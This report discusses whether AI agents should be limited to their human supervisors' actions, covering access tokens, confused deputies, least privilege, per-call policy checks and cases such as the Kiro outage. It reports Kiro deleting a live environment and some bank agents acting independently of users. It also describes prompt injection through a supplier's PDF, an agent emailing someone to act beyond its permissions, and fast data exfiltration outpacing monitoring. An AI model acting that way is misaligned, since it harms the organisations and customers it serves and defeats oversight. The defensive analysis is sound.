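# Should AI agents be given only the actions their human supervisors can also take?

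## What it means to give an agent only its supervisor's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by choosing actions, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Agents write and run software, fill in web forms, manage files and submit expenses. Whoever deploys an agent decides what it can do, including which programs it can open, which files it can change and whether it can spend money. An agent's action set is everything it is technically able to do in a given deployment.

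One way to limit an agent's actions is to allow only those its supervisor can also take, a proposal this report calls the same-actions rule. The supervisor is the person responsible for the agent's work, who may be its user, an engineer or a professional such as a doctor. The rule is appealing because organisations have long experience of dealing with what people can do and the mistakes they make. But "can" has at least three meanings here, so an agent may satisfy the rule in one sense and break it in another.

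### How software fixes an agent's action set

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex turns this text into actions. A program called the harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to take an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

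An agent affects the world only when a program carries out one of its calls, and somebody can set a limit in each such program. For example, an agent might handle invoices for an accounts clerk. Suppliers send invoices to a shared mailbox, and the agent reads each one, identifies the supplier and order, enters the invoice in the accounting system and prepares the payment. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a similar agent, which watches a mailbox, analyses the invoices that arrive and shows drafts to people the company calls "agent supervisors". Microsoft's agent can match an invoice to the wrong vendor or account, so the company tells customers to review every draft before they approve it.

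The invoice agent acts through tools, which are functions that software offers it, such as "read mailbox", "create draft invoice" or "send email". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of receipts from a business trip, which a model without tools can read but cannot file. Many tools work through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs use other software without its screens and buttons. API functions often allow more than the task requires. For example, a function that updates a supplier's record may change a phone number or a bank account, so an agent that only needs to update phone numbers can also change bank accounts.

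The accounting system also checks which account a call comes from and applies that account's permissions, which are what the system will let an account or program do, whether or not it is wise. An agent that logs in as the clerk has all the clerk's permissions. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can restrict its access. Microsoft, for example, lets customers restrict such agents in the same way as any other user.

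Finally, a sandbox is a closed-off computing environment meant to contain the effects of actions taken inside it. Sandboxes don't contain everything an agent does. The one in Codex covers the tool that runs commands on the user's machine, but Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A similar sandbox would keep the invoice agent from damaging the clerk's files, but it would not stop a payment order that the agent sent through the bank's API.

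The agent's possible actions usually can't be put in a list and compared with a list of the clerk's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from the permissions that authorise it to use them. It advises deployers to consider every action that an affordance could enable. For "send email", those actions include sending one polite query to a supplier, sending five thousand queries, attaching the whole ledger, and persuading a colleague to make a payment. A tool that runs arbitrary commands is even more open-ended. Nobody writes out such sets in full, so any comparison between the agent's actions and the clerk's depends on how finely one describes an action.

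### May do, can do, can judge

On the permission reading of the same-actions rule, the agent may do only what its supervisor may do. If the clerk's account cannot approve payments above £5,000, neither can the agent. Ordinary access controls can enforce the rule on this reading, because it depends only on permissions that a computer system already stores.

The ability reading is stricter, because the supervisor must be able to carry out the action in practice, with the same controls and at the same speed. An agent can use nearly the same controls as a person. OpenAI's Operator, as Kolt (2026) describes it, works through a web browser much as human users do. But an agent can act much faster. Silverlock points out in *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet company Cloudflare, that companies tuned their alarms and data-loss controls to people. An agent with a database connection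 and a route to the internet can read a table and send it to an outside address before such a control has finished sampling. The clerk is also allowed to read the table, and could copy it out record by record over several weeks. Both can take each step, but the clerk cannot complete the whole sequence in four seconds.

On the judgement reading, the supervisor must be able to tell, in time to intervene, whether the action is a good one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, it has notified the person but given them no control.

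The invoice agent shows that these readings can give different answers. Suppose an email says that a supplier has a new bank account. The clerk is allowed to change the record and can do so in a few clicks, but can't tell from the screen whether the new account belongs to the supplier or to a fraudster, and has to phone someone to find out. The change therefore passes on permission and ability but fails on judgement. An £8,000 payment for a delivery that the clerk unpacked that morning passes on judgement and fails on permission, because the clerk knows that the firm owes the money but has no authority to send it.

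### Doing a thing and checking it

People who can do a job can usually tell whether someone else has done it well. But people can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves, or misjudge work they could have done. These exceptions matter more for agents than for human assistants.

| Action | Can the supervisor perform it? | Can the supervisor check it before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| A short email asking a supplier for a missing order number | Yes | Yes, by reading it |
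| A long shell command, that is, a typed instruction to the operating system, which moves and renames a year of files | Yes, by pasting it in and pressing Enter | Often not, without knowing every option in it |
| A machine-checked mathematical proof | Perhaps not: the supervisor may be unable to find it | Yes, by running a program that verifies each step |
| Move 37, from the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol | Yes, any player may put a stone there, though players would not have chosen to | No, not when it was played |

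Everyday shell commands give a good reason not to rely on the ability reading alone. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for permission before it ran potentially harmful commands. Lee often did not understand what a command would do or why the agent was asking to run it. He got tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many common ones. Lee could have run any of these commands himself, so the ability reading would allow them even though he often did not understand them.

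Systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof write proofs in a formal language that a separate program can verify. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can still rely on it, as long as the theorem it proves is the one they wanted.

Move 37 is an unusual example here, because people usually cite it as evidence of machine creativity. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that AlphaGo had no arm, so Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed its stones by hand. The rules of Go also give both players the same kind of move, so a same-actions rule that limited only permissions or physical abilities would have allowed Move 37. A supervisor with a veto and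 the commentators' understanding of Go might well have blocked it, and lost a winning move. Yet the commentators couldn't tell this brilliant move from a blunder at the time, and a supervisor who approves everything that looks like a blunder will approve real blunders too, though in a board game the result is only a lost game.

### Why one might want the rule

A clerk who has entered invoices for years knows how the work goes wrong, for example that suppliers attach the original invoice to a reminder and careless people then pay twice. If the agent has only the clerk's actions, the clerk has a fair chance of foreseeing what those actions can lead to. Stix and colleagues advise thinking through everything an affordance could enable, which is feasible for the clerk in this case but close to hopeless for a tool the clerk has never used.

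The clerk can also take over from the agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists interruption, pausing and takeover as ways to keep the environment from changing faster than humans can make corrections. Takeover requires someone who can finish the job. If the agent stops after thirty of eighty payments, someone has to work out which thirty were sent and send the other fifty.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a supervisor who can handle one invoice may not be able to handle all of them. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose loan-approval chatbot fails in 1% of cases, which a few staff handle. When a shared fault takes down all of the chatbots at once, the staff cannot keep up and approvals stop. Supervisors can also lose skills over time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*,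 Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems erodes the abilities that reliable oversight needs. A clerk who could have done the agent's job in January may be out of practice by December, and applying the same-actions rule only once, at deployment, will miss the change.

Being able to repeat the agent's work is a more modest benefit, but probably a more reliable one. The clerk can re-enter twenty of last month's invoices from the originals and compare the results with the agent's to get a rough idea of how often it errs. The clerk has to be able to enter invoices, but doesn't have to match the agent's speed or know how the model works.

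The last argument for the same-actions rule concerns accountability. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. It does seem fairer to blame the clerk for an agent's payment that the clerk could have made and could have recognised as wrong than for the result of a process the clerk couldn't understand. But the "human entity" may be a company, and companies are routinely held accountable for work that none of their supervisors could do alone. Accountability therefore supports the rule only where someone intends to hold an individual accountable.

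### It may permit too much and forbid too much

In a small firm, a clerk may be able to read the entire ledger, write to every supplier and delete records. Employers accept this because the clerk is slow, knows the business and has a job to lose. The same-actions rule would let the agent have all these powers without any of those restraints.

Unlike most of the clerk's software, the invoice agent is also open to prompt injection, because its work consists of reading documents from strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A supplier's PDF could contain an instruction, invisible to the clerk, to change a bank account. As Anthropic observes, the more tools an agent can use, the more an attacker can do after getting in, and a tool is just as useful to the attacker when the clerk has it too.

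Banning an action also doesn't always keep the agent from bringing it about. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade the recipient to do something the agent is not allowed to do itself. The clerk could also send such an email.

The ability reading also rules out useful work. An agent could search ten years of paid invoices for duplicates overnight, which no clerk could do, and might recover money without changing any records. Shavit and colleagues list among the benefits of agents that they can complete tasks beyond their users' skills, such as specialised coding, and let one user take many more actions than before. The ability reading removes both benefits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar complaint about human oversight in general, which can be costly enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their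 ability to work autonomously. The AI researcher John Schulman, who proposed a form of human approval in the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, worried that regulators would use it to keep AI systems out of jobs they could do.

Both complaints arise because knowing whether a person could perform an action doesn't help much in judging how much damage it can do or whether anyone can reverse it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends using an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity to determine where a human should decide. By that standard, the overnight search needs hardly any supervision and the change of bank account needs a great deal, whereas the ability reading implies the opposite.

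### Where the idea comes from, and who defends it

An older, related idea concerns an agent's judgement rather than which actions it can take. *Human in the counterfactual loop*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, considers a system that acts on the judgement a human overseer would have given if consulted. Such a system might make errors that a real overseer would catch, but none would come from its preferences differing from the overseer's.

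Limits on an agent's actions are one of seven practices that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023. They suggest that a user should expressly authorise decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, and that deployers should block some actions outright, such as controlling weapons. An agent might also "time out" at intervals until a person reviews and reauthorises it. For actions that do not need prior approval, they recommend keeping a ledger that the user can read afterwards and making the actions easier to reverse. They acknowledge that such limits make agents less capable and useful, and that people who must approve many decisions quickly will consider each one less carefully. Unlike the same-actions rule, their restrictions on large payments and weapons depend on the stakes and not on whether a human could do the same thing, since people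 do both.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, later distinguished agency from autonomy, a distinction the 2023 paper had left implicit. In the essay, an agent's agency depends on the tools it has, and its autonomy is the extent to which its designers let it operate without the user. An agent that can only call a calculator, but does so all day with nobody watching, has low agency and high autonomy. One that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

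The essay sorts autonomy into five levels by the user's role, and the invoice agent could work at any of them with the same tools. As an operator, the clerk enters the invoices and the agent suggests an account code on request. As a collaborator, the clerk splits the invoices with the agent and can take over its half at any time. As a consultant, the clerk comments on the agent's plan and can pause it, but may have no way to take over. As an approver, the clerk hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off on something consequential. As an observer, the clerk can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch. The essay describes some cases where this last role could be appropriate, such as when the material is so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse, or when the agent works in a closed environment.

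The same-actions rule fixes an agent's agency, but the main reasons for wanting the rule, foresight and takeover, depend at least as much on autonomy. This problem is separate from the objections about scope. If an agent has exactly the clerk's permissions but the clerk only observes, the clerk cannot take over until the work is done. A far more powerful agent that has the clerk as a collaborator might be easier to correct.

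Perhaps for that reason, nobody seems to defend the strict rule, which applies all three readings at once, though parts of it have defenders. Microsoft limits agents on Windows to the permissions of the user who starts them, but its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) combines this limit with least privilege, the security principle that a program or person gets only the permissions the present task needs. Lee, in the essay for Understanding AI, argues that the methods organisations use to supervise staff will work for agents too, with tighter access than staff get. Lee also expects the people who approve high-stakes decisions to keep demanding proposals that humans can understand, which is the judgement reading applied to those decisions. The ability reading has the least support. Silverlock takes the danger of machine speed seriously but does not try to slow agents to a human pace, and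 instead proposes automatic controls that act as fast as the agent does and a smaller set of actions for each task.

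## Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person it acts for

Access controls can limit an agent to its supervisor's permissions only if they can identify the supervisor, and many agents connect to other software in ways that hide who that is.

### How a person's permissions reach an agent

Suppose the accounts clerk starts the invoice agent. The clerk first signs in to the company's identity service, typically with a password and a second proof such as a code from a phone. The service asks whether the agent may act for the clerk, and for which purposes. If the clerk agrees, the service issues an access token, which is signed data that the agent presents instead of a password. The token usually identifies both the clerk and the agent, lists the kinds of action it covers (its scope) and expires after a set time, often about an hour. OAuth, a widely used standard for this kind of delegation,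 lets the clerk grant access without revealing the password to the agent.

The agent attaches the token to every call. The accounting system verifies the token's signature and expiry time, checks that the scope covers the call and looks up what the clerk may do. It then carries out the call or refuses it. A call may pass through several programs, and Microsoft recommends that each of them repeat the checks, because a bad call can get through if even one program relies on an earlier one to have checked it.

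The last step is to log each action. Microsoft recommends recording the agent, the role and scope it used, the action, the resource, the time and the person it acted for, along with an identifier that links entries about the same request across systems. Without these details, investigators may see that the agent deleted a supplier's record but not who authorised the deletion.

Sometimes no person signs in. The security firm Compass Security (2026) lists three ways an agent can obtain a token in Microsoft's identity system for agents: on behalf of a user, through a user account of its own, or autonomously. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can also grant permissions to the software itself. In that case the accounting system has no user whose permissions it can check. If the invoice agent runs overnight this way, the same-actions rule holds only if the administrator has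 copied the clerk's limits into the agent's role and updates them when the clerk changes jobs.

### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and separate accounts

Organisations can connect an agent to their systems in three main ways, which differ in whose permissions the agent has and how easily anyone can trace or stop it.

| Design | Whose permissions apply | What the log shows | How to stop the agent |
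|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the clerk's login | The clerk's, in full | The clerk did everything | Change the clerk's password and end open sessions |
| The agent uses one service account for all its users | The service account's, which may exceed any single user's | The service account did everything | Shut off the account for everyone |
| The agent has its own account with a named owner | Those an administrator gives the agent | The agent acted and, if the log is good, for whom | Suspend the agent's account |

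An agent that logs in with a person's own credentials has the same permissions as that person, but nobody can later separate the person's mistakes from the agent's. US banks ran into this problem in 2026, when customers gave agents their usernames and passwords. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, that many banks could not tell whether a customer was directing an agent's activity. Some of the agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had not observed any rogue agents on its platforms.

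A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. It is convenient because a developer sets it up once for every user. Microsoft advises against reusing such accounts for agents because when several agents share one password or key, nobody can tell which of them acted, and revoking access takes longer.

Microsoft instead recommends a separate account for each agent, with a written purpose and a named owner who handles approvals and incidents. A company can then suspend the agent without locking out the person it acts for. Separate accounts need upkeep, and Microsoft lists missing owners and stale credentials among the common problems. It also notes that agents usually lack the signals companies use to check human sign-ins, such as a second proof of identity, a known device or a location. In Microsoft's system, several agent identities can depend on one "blueprint" that holds their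 login credentials. Compass Security warns that a thief who obtains those credentials may affect all of the agents.

An agent with its own account can still exceed its user's permissions. An administrator can give the account more permissions than the user has, and the user can then use the extra ones by asking the agent to act.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a paper about a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run). The compiler had permission to write to a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user could not have written to that file directly, but the operating system checked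 only the compiler's permission and did not connect the file name with the user who had supplied it.

An agent with a shared account can make the same mistake with payroll. Suppose a finance department runs one agent for everybody, and its service account can read payroll because the payroll manager uses the agent too. A junior clerk, who has no access to payroll, asks the agent whether last month's overtime claims look high compared with people's salaries. The agent requests the salaries from the payroll system, which checks that the service account's token is valid and that the account may read payroll, then returns the data. The agent then gives the clerk a table of colleagues' pay.

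Every check in this sequence passed, and the clerk didn't break into anything. The payroll system checked the agent's permissions when it should have checked the clerk's. With some agents, it couldn't have checked the user's permissions because users don't sign in. Microsoft (2026) describes a help-desk agent whose maker decides not to require sign-in because only employees will use it. Microsoft says that such agents are common and that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates one.

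If the department only instructs the agent not to discuss pay with junior staff, the agent may still do so, because the model can misjudge who is asking or follow planted text that overrides the instruction. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software flaws, advises against relying on the model to decide whether a request is allowed. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which it traces to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. In one of its examples, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's files.

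OWASP advises carrying out each action in the context of the user who asked for it, with the minimum privileges necessary, and having the receiving system decide whether to allow it. For example, a tool that reads a user's code repository should have the user sign in through OAuth and should request only the access needed to read it. In the payroll case, the payroll system would receive a token identifying the junior clerk and would reject the request.

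### The remedy as a formula

User-specific credentials keep the agent from exceeding the clerk's permissions, but they still let it use all of them. An organisation can narrow the agent's action set further by combining three lists:

allowed actions = person's permissions ∩ task's permissions ∩ organisation's policy

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent may take only the actions that appear in all three lists. Suppose the task is to enter this morning's invoices. One has new bank details for the supplier, and another is for more than £5,000.

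| Action | May the clerk do it? | Does the task call for it? | Does policy let agents do it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Create a draft invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Close a supplier's record | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Approve a payment above £5,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
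| Read payroll | No | No | Yes | Refused |

The first two lists share three actions: reading invoices, creating drafts and changing bank accounts. The organisation's policy removes the third, leaving the agent with two. Each of the three lists is the only reason for one of the refusals. If the payroll manager asks the same agent for a salary report, the agent may read payroll because all three lists include that action.

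Intersecting the clerk's permissions with the task's list can remove actions but never add any. A careless list may therefore give the agent permissions the task doesn't need, but never any that the clerk lacks. The same holds if the invoice agent passes part of the job to a second agent, as long as the second agent's permissions are intersected with the first's. Choosing the task's list well is a separate, harder problem.

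Microsoft's identity system has a built-in example of the policy list. It blocks agents from holding some broad permissions, such as full control of all user accounts or of administrative roles. Human administrators hold such powers themselves, but they cannot override the block on agents for at least some of these permissions.

One weakness of limiting an agent to its user's permissions is that the limit applies to each action separately, while harm can come from a combination of actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but together they let the agent combine information and take a series of actions that nobody authorised as a whole.

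The formula also depends on knowing who is behind a request. An agent that follows hidden instructions in a supplier's PDF does so with the clerk's token. If the instructions are to draft an invoice for goods that never arrived, the formula allows it, because the clerk may create drafts and the task calls for them. This is the confused deputy again, but the person misusing the agent never signs in, so there is no second set of permissions to intersect. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) makes a similar point about an agent that approves expenses. Someone can talk it into approving a fake reimbursement even if its access is exactly right, but it still can't access payroll.

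### Microsoft's principle for Windows

Microsoft does not allow Windows agents "permissions or capabilities exceeding that of the initiating user", including administrative rights. It also requires an agent's privileges to be granular, specific and limited in time.

Windows runs each agent under its own standard account, separate from the user's, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The user can share files with the agent much as they would with another person who uses the computer. Windows then applies its ordinary access control lists, which record which accounts may open which files. In Microsoft's late 2025 preview, an agent could get access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and needed the user's authorisation to reach other personal data. Later preview builds let the user choose for each agent whether to allow access to the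 six folders always, never or only after asking. The agent works in a contained workspace, and Windows can distinguish its actions from the user's.

The wording of the principle goes further than this. Accounts and access lists limit an agent's permissions, but "capabilities" would ordinarily also include what the agent can do with those permissions. Nothing in the design Microsoft describes slows an agent to its user's speed or keeps it from operating a program the user never learned. The workspace exists partly so that the agent can work while the user does something else. If "capabilities" has its ordinary meaning, the principle limits both an agent's permissions and its abilities, but the software enforces only the limit on permissions.

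A separate account doesn't guarantee that the agent's permissions are a subset of the user's. Agent accounts can open any folder that is open to all signed-in users, so if an administrator denied one employee access to such a folder, the employee's agent could still open it unless the administrator blocked the agent too. This is probably rare on a home computer. To prevent it, Windows would have to compare the two accounts at each access, as the formula does. Microsoft's description mentions sharing and consent but no such comparison. The time limit is also less strict in practice, since a user can give an agent permanent access to all six folders. Microsoft calls the feature experimental and has promised stricter rules for agent accounts.

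Microsoft has since placed more emphasis on least privilege. In an October 2026 post that Brown quotes, Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice president responsible for identity, wrote that an agent "should not automatically inherit all the standing access of its user". On this view, the user's permissions are an upper limit that the agent should rarely reach.

### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows why an organisation might give an agent fewer permissions than the person it acts for. In mid-December 2025, engineers there let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report on the incident, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to that report,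 Kiro chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours.

The *Financial Times* also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval before making changes, which AWS would normally require. Employees described another recent outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

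Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one region, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The company calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it differently. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

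The two accounts disagree about blame, but both are compatible with the fact that Kiro worked with an engineer's permissions, which were enough to delete a live environment. The outage therefore happened even though Kiro's access satisfied the same-actions rule, read as a rule about permissions.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but an engineer asked to fix a fault in a live service has good reasons not to start by deleting it, such as having to explain the deletion to colleagues. An overly broad role may therefore go unnoticed for years because nobody uses the dangerous part of it. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs and so has an interest in the argument, argues in a commentary on the outage that the human operator's safeguard had been a colleague asking "are you sure?", which Kiro lacked.

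Unused permissions seem to be very common. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that less than 5% of the permissions granted in cloud systems are used. An employee may not know about the permissions they never use. An agent with the same permissions may find some of these while searching for any way to complete its task, so in practice it has many more actions available than the employee did.

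One outage can't show that agents make more mistakes than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, and neither account includes the error rates needed to check. It is also unclear whether Kiro asked for permission to delete the environment. If it did and an engineer agreed, the approval was part of the failure.

Still, Amazon's remedy of mandatory peer review fits the view that the permissions had relied on human habits. Engineers could previously skip a second person's approval, but now they need it to get access. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. Review by another agent with the same tendencies would presumably add much less than review by a colleague.

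In March 2026, Amazon's retail business decided to have senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A briefing note had listed such changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents". Amazon told Fortune (2026) and others that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before engineers met to discuss it. The sign-off rule departs from equal permissions because it puts a condition on AI-assisted work that may not apply to an engineer's own work.

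### When the other side refuses the agent

In the examples so far, the person and the service have belonged to the same organisation. A bank customer's agent, however, deals with an institution that never agreed to employ it. On 13 October 2026 JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into its systems, because the risk to clients and to the bank was too great. In *'You don't want rogue agents'*, Hong (2026) reports a spokesperson saying that the bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to use a customer's credentials. An agent that a customer has chosen and authorised is therefore not allowed to make transfers that the customer may make.

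In terms of the formula, the bank has its own policy list, which doesn't include transfers by outside agents. JPMorgan still supports data sharing through open-banking providers, companies that pass on account information with the customer's authorisation. Brown, citing CNBC, writes that an agent can see a balance this way but cannot send money or pay a bill. The brokerage Charles Schwab plans something similar, according to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as customers, but intends to open a controlled channel through which outside models can read balances and investment research without making transfers. Its chief executive said the company was concerned less about AI than about outside agents that use borrowed credentials and are beyond Schwab's control.

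Banks also have commercial reasons for caution. JPMorgan is piloting its own agent that moves customers' money, and Schwab is promoting its own assistant. But liability is a real concern too. JPMorgan's executives said customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials took an unwanted action, and a bank that can't tell the agent from the customer will struggle to establish which of them acted.

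Alan Karp, who has long advocated designs that let people safely delegate narrow permissions, objects to refusals of this kind in general in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026). A ban can backfire. A customer who wants an agent to pay bills but has no approved way to authorise it can still give it a password. The bank then knows less than it would if the agent had a separate account. JPMorgan says it is working on a safer way to support agents. Meta, whose personal agent Muse is among those affected by the bank's policy, is developing a standard for agents to identify themselves to companies and show that they have the customer's permission.

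Courts have also considered whether a customer's permission extends to an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, the maker of a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the court saw strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. On this view, Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the shopper's consent.

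The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works, as described in Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026). Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The shopper's browser, rather than Perplexity's servers, contacts Amazon. The court rejected one judge's suggestion at the hearing, reported by Stockopedia, that the user might be giving Perplexity a key to enter Amazon's computers. It held that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, that the assistant is a tool, and that "it was the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

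The legal argument is that because the agent acts through the shopper's browser and account, using a borrowed login, the law treats its visits as the shopper's. But the ruling is narrow. It concerned a preliminary order, so it addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win. It also dealt with an assistant on the user's own machine, and the result might differ for an agent that logs in from its maker's servers. The court did not require Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still set rules for them in its terms of service.

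The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, and the case went back to the district court (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). By 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint there, alleging that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also blocked Muse from its store. An agent can therefore be shut out of Amazon even when the shopper it acts for has every right to buy there and commits no hacking offence by sending it.

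## Giving an agent fewer permissions than the person has

Under the principle of least privilege, Kiro would have received only the permissions its change required, rather than all the permissions the AWS engineers had. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes their rule that a program should operate using "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

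Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its job requires, which are usually fewer than its supervisor's permissions, the limit under the same-actions rule. A clerk's account has to cover everything the clerk might do in a year, because adjusting it before every invoice would take an administrator too much time. But software can give an agent new permissions for each task and withdraw them when the task ends.

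More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and its companion report on agents lists least privilege first among ten principles. The report recommends giving an agent only the capabilities it needs for the job at hand, adjusting them when the job changes, and requiring explicit authorisation for any further access. It calls the principle "one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus" in managing the risks of agents, although it is not yet an enforceable regulation. This is agreement about good practice, and how well the practice works has to be tested in experiments.

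### Checking each tool call

An account's permissions usually cover whole tools or records, but a single task calls for finer limits, for example on whom an agent may email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and enforces such limits. The program follows a list of rules, called a policy. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool depending on their arguments, which are the values in a call, such as a recipient or an amount.

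When the agent proposes a call, the program checks that tool's "forbid" rules first. If none applies, it looks for an "allow" rule whose conditions the call meets. A call that matches no rule doesn't run. The policy's author chooses whether the program responds to a blocked call by ending the run, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else. The program only compares names and values, so nothing the agent has read can change the result.

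A policy for entering this morning's invoices might look like this:

```
allow   read_mailbox   when folder = "Invoices"
forbid  create_draft   when amount > 5000; if blocked, ask the clerk
allow   create_draft   when supplier is on the approved list
allow   send_email     when recipient = supplier's address on file
```

Suppose the agent reads three emails from Harlow Paper, an approved supplier, and proposes a call after each.

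| Proposed call | Rule that applies | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Create a draft for Harlow Paper, £640 | The supplier is on the approved list | Creates the draft |
| Create a draft for Harlow Paper, £7,400 | The amount is above £5,000 | Asks the clerk |
| Change Harlow Paper's bank account | None | Refuses and returns an error |

The program refuses any call the policy doesn't include, so nobody had to foresee the third one. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) would also let a checking program narrow a call. For example, it could change the invoice agent's request for the whole mailbox to a request for the Invoices folder.

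Some tasks don't reveal at the start what they will require. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says, so the first policy can allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack. At this point Progent has a model propose a new policy, and a separate program compares it with the old one. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

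A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The comparing program is an SMT solver, which works out whether a logical formula can ever be true, so it covers every possible argument and not just a sample.

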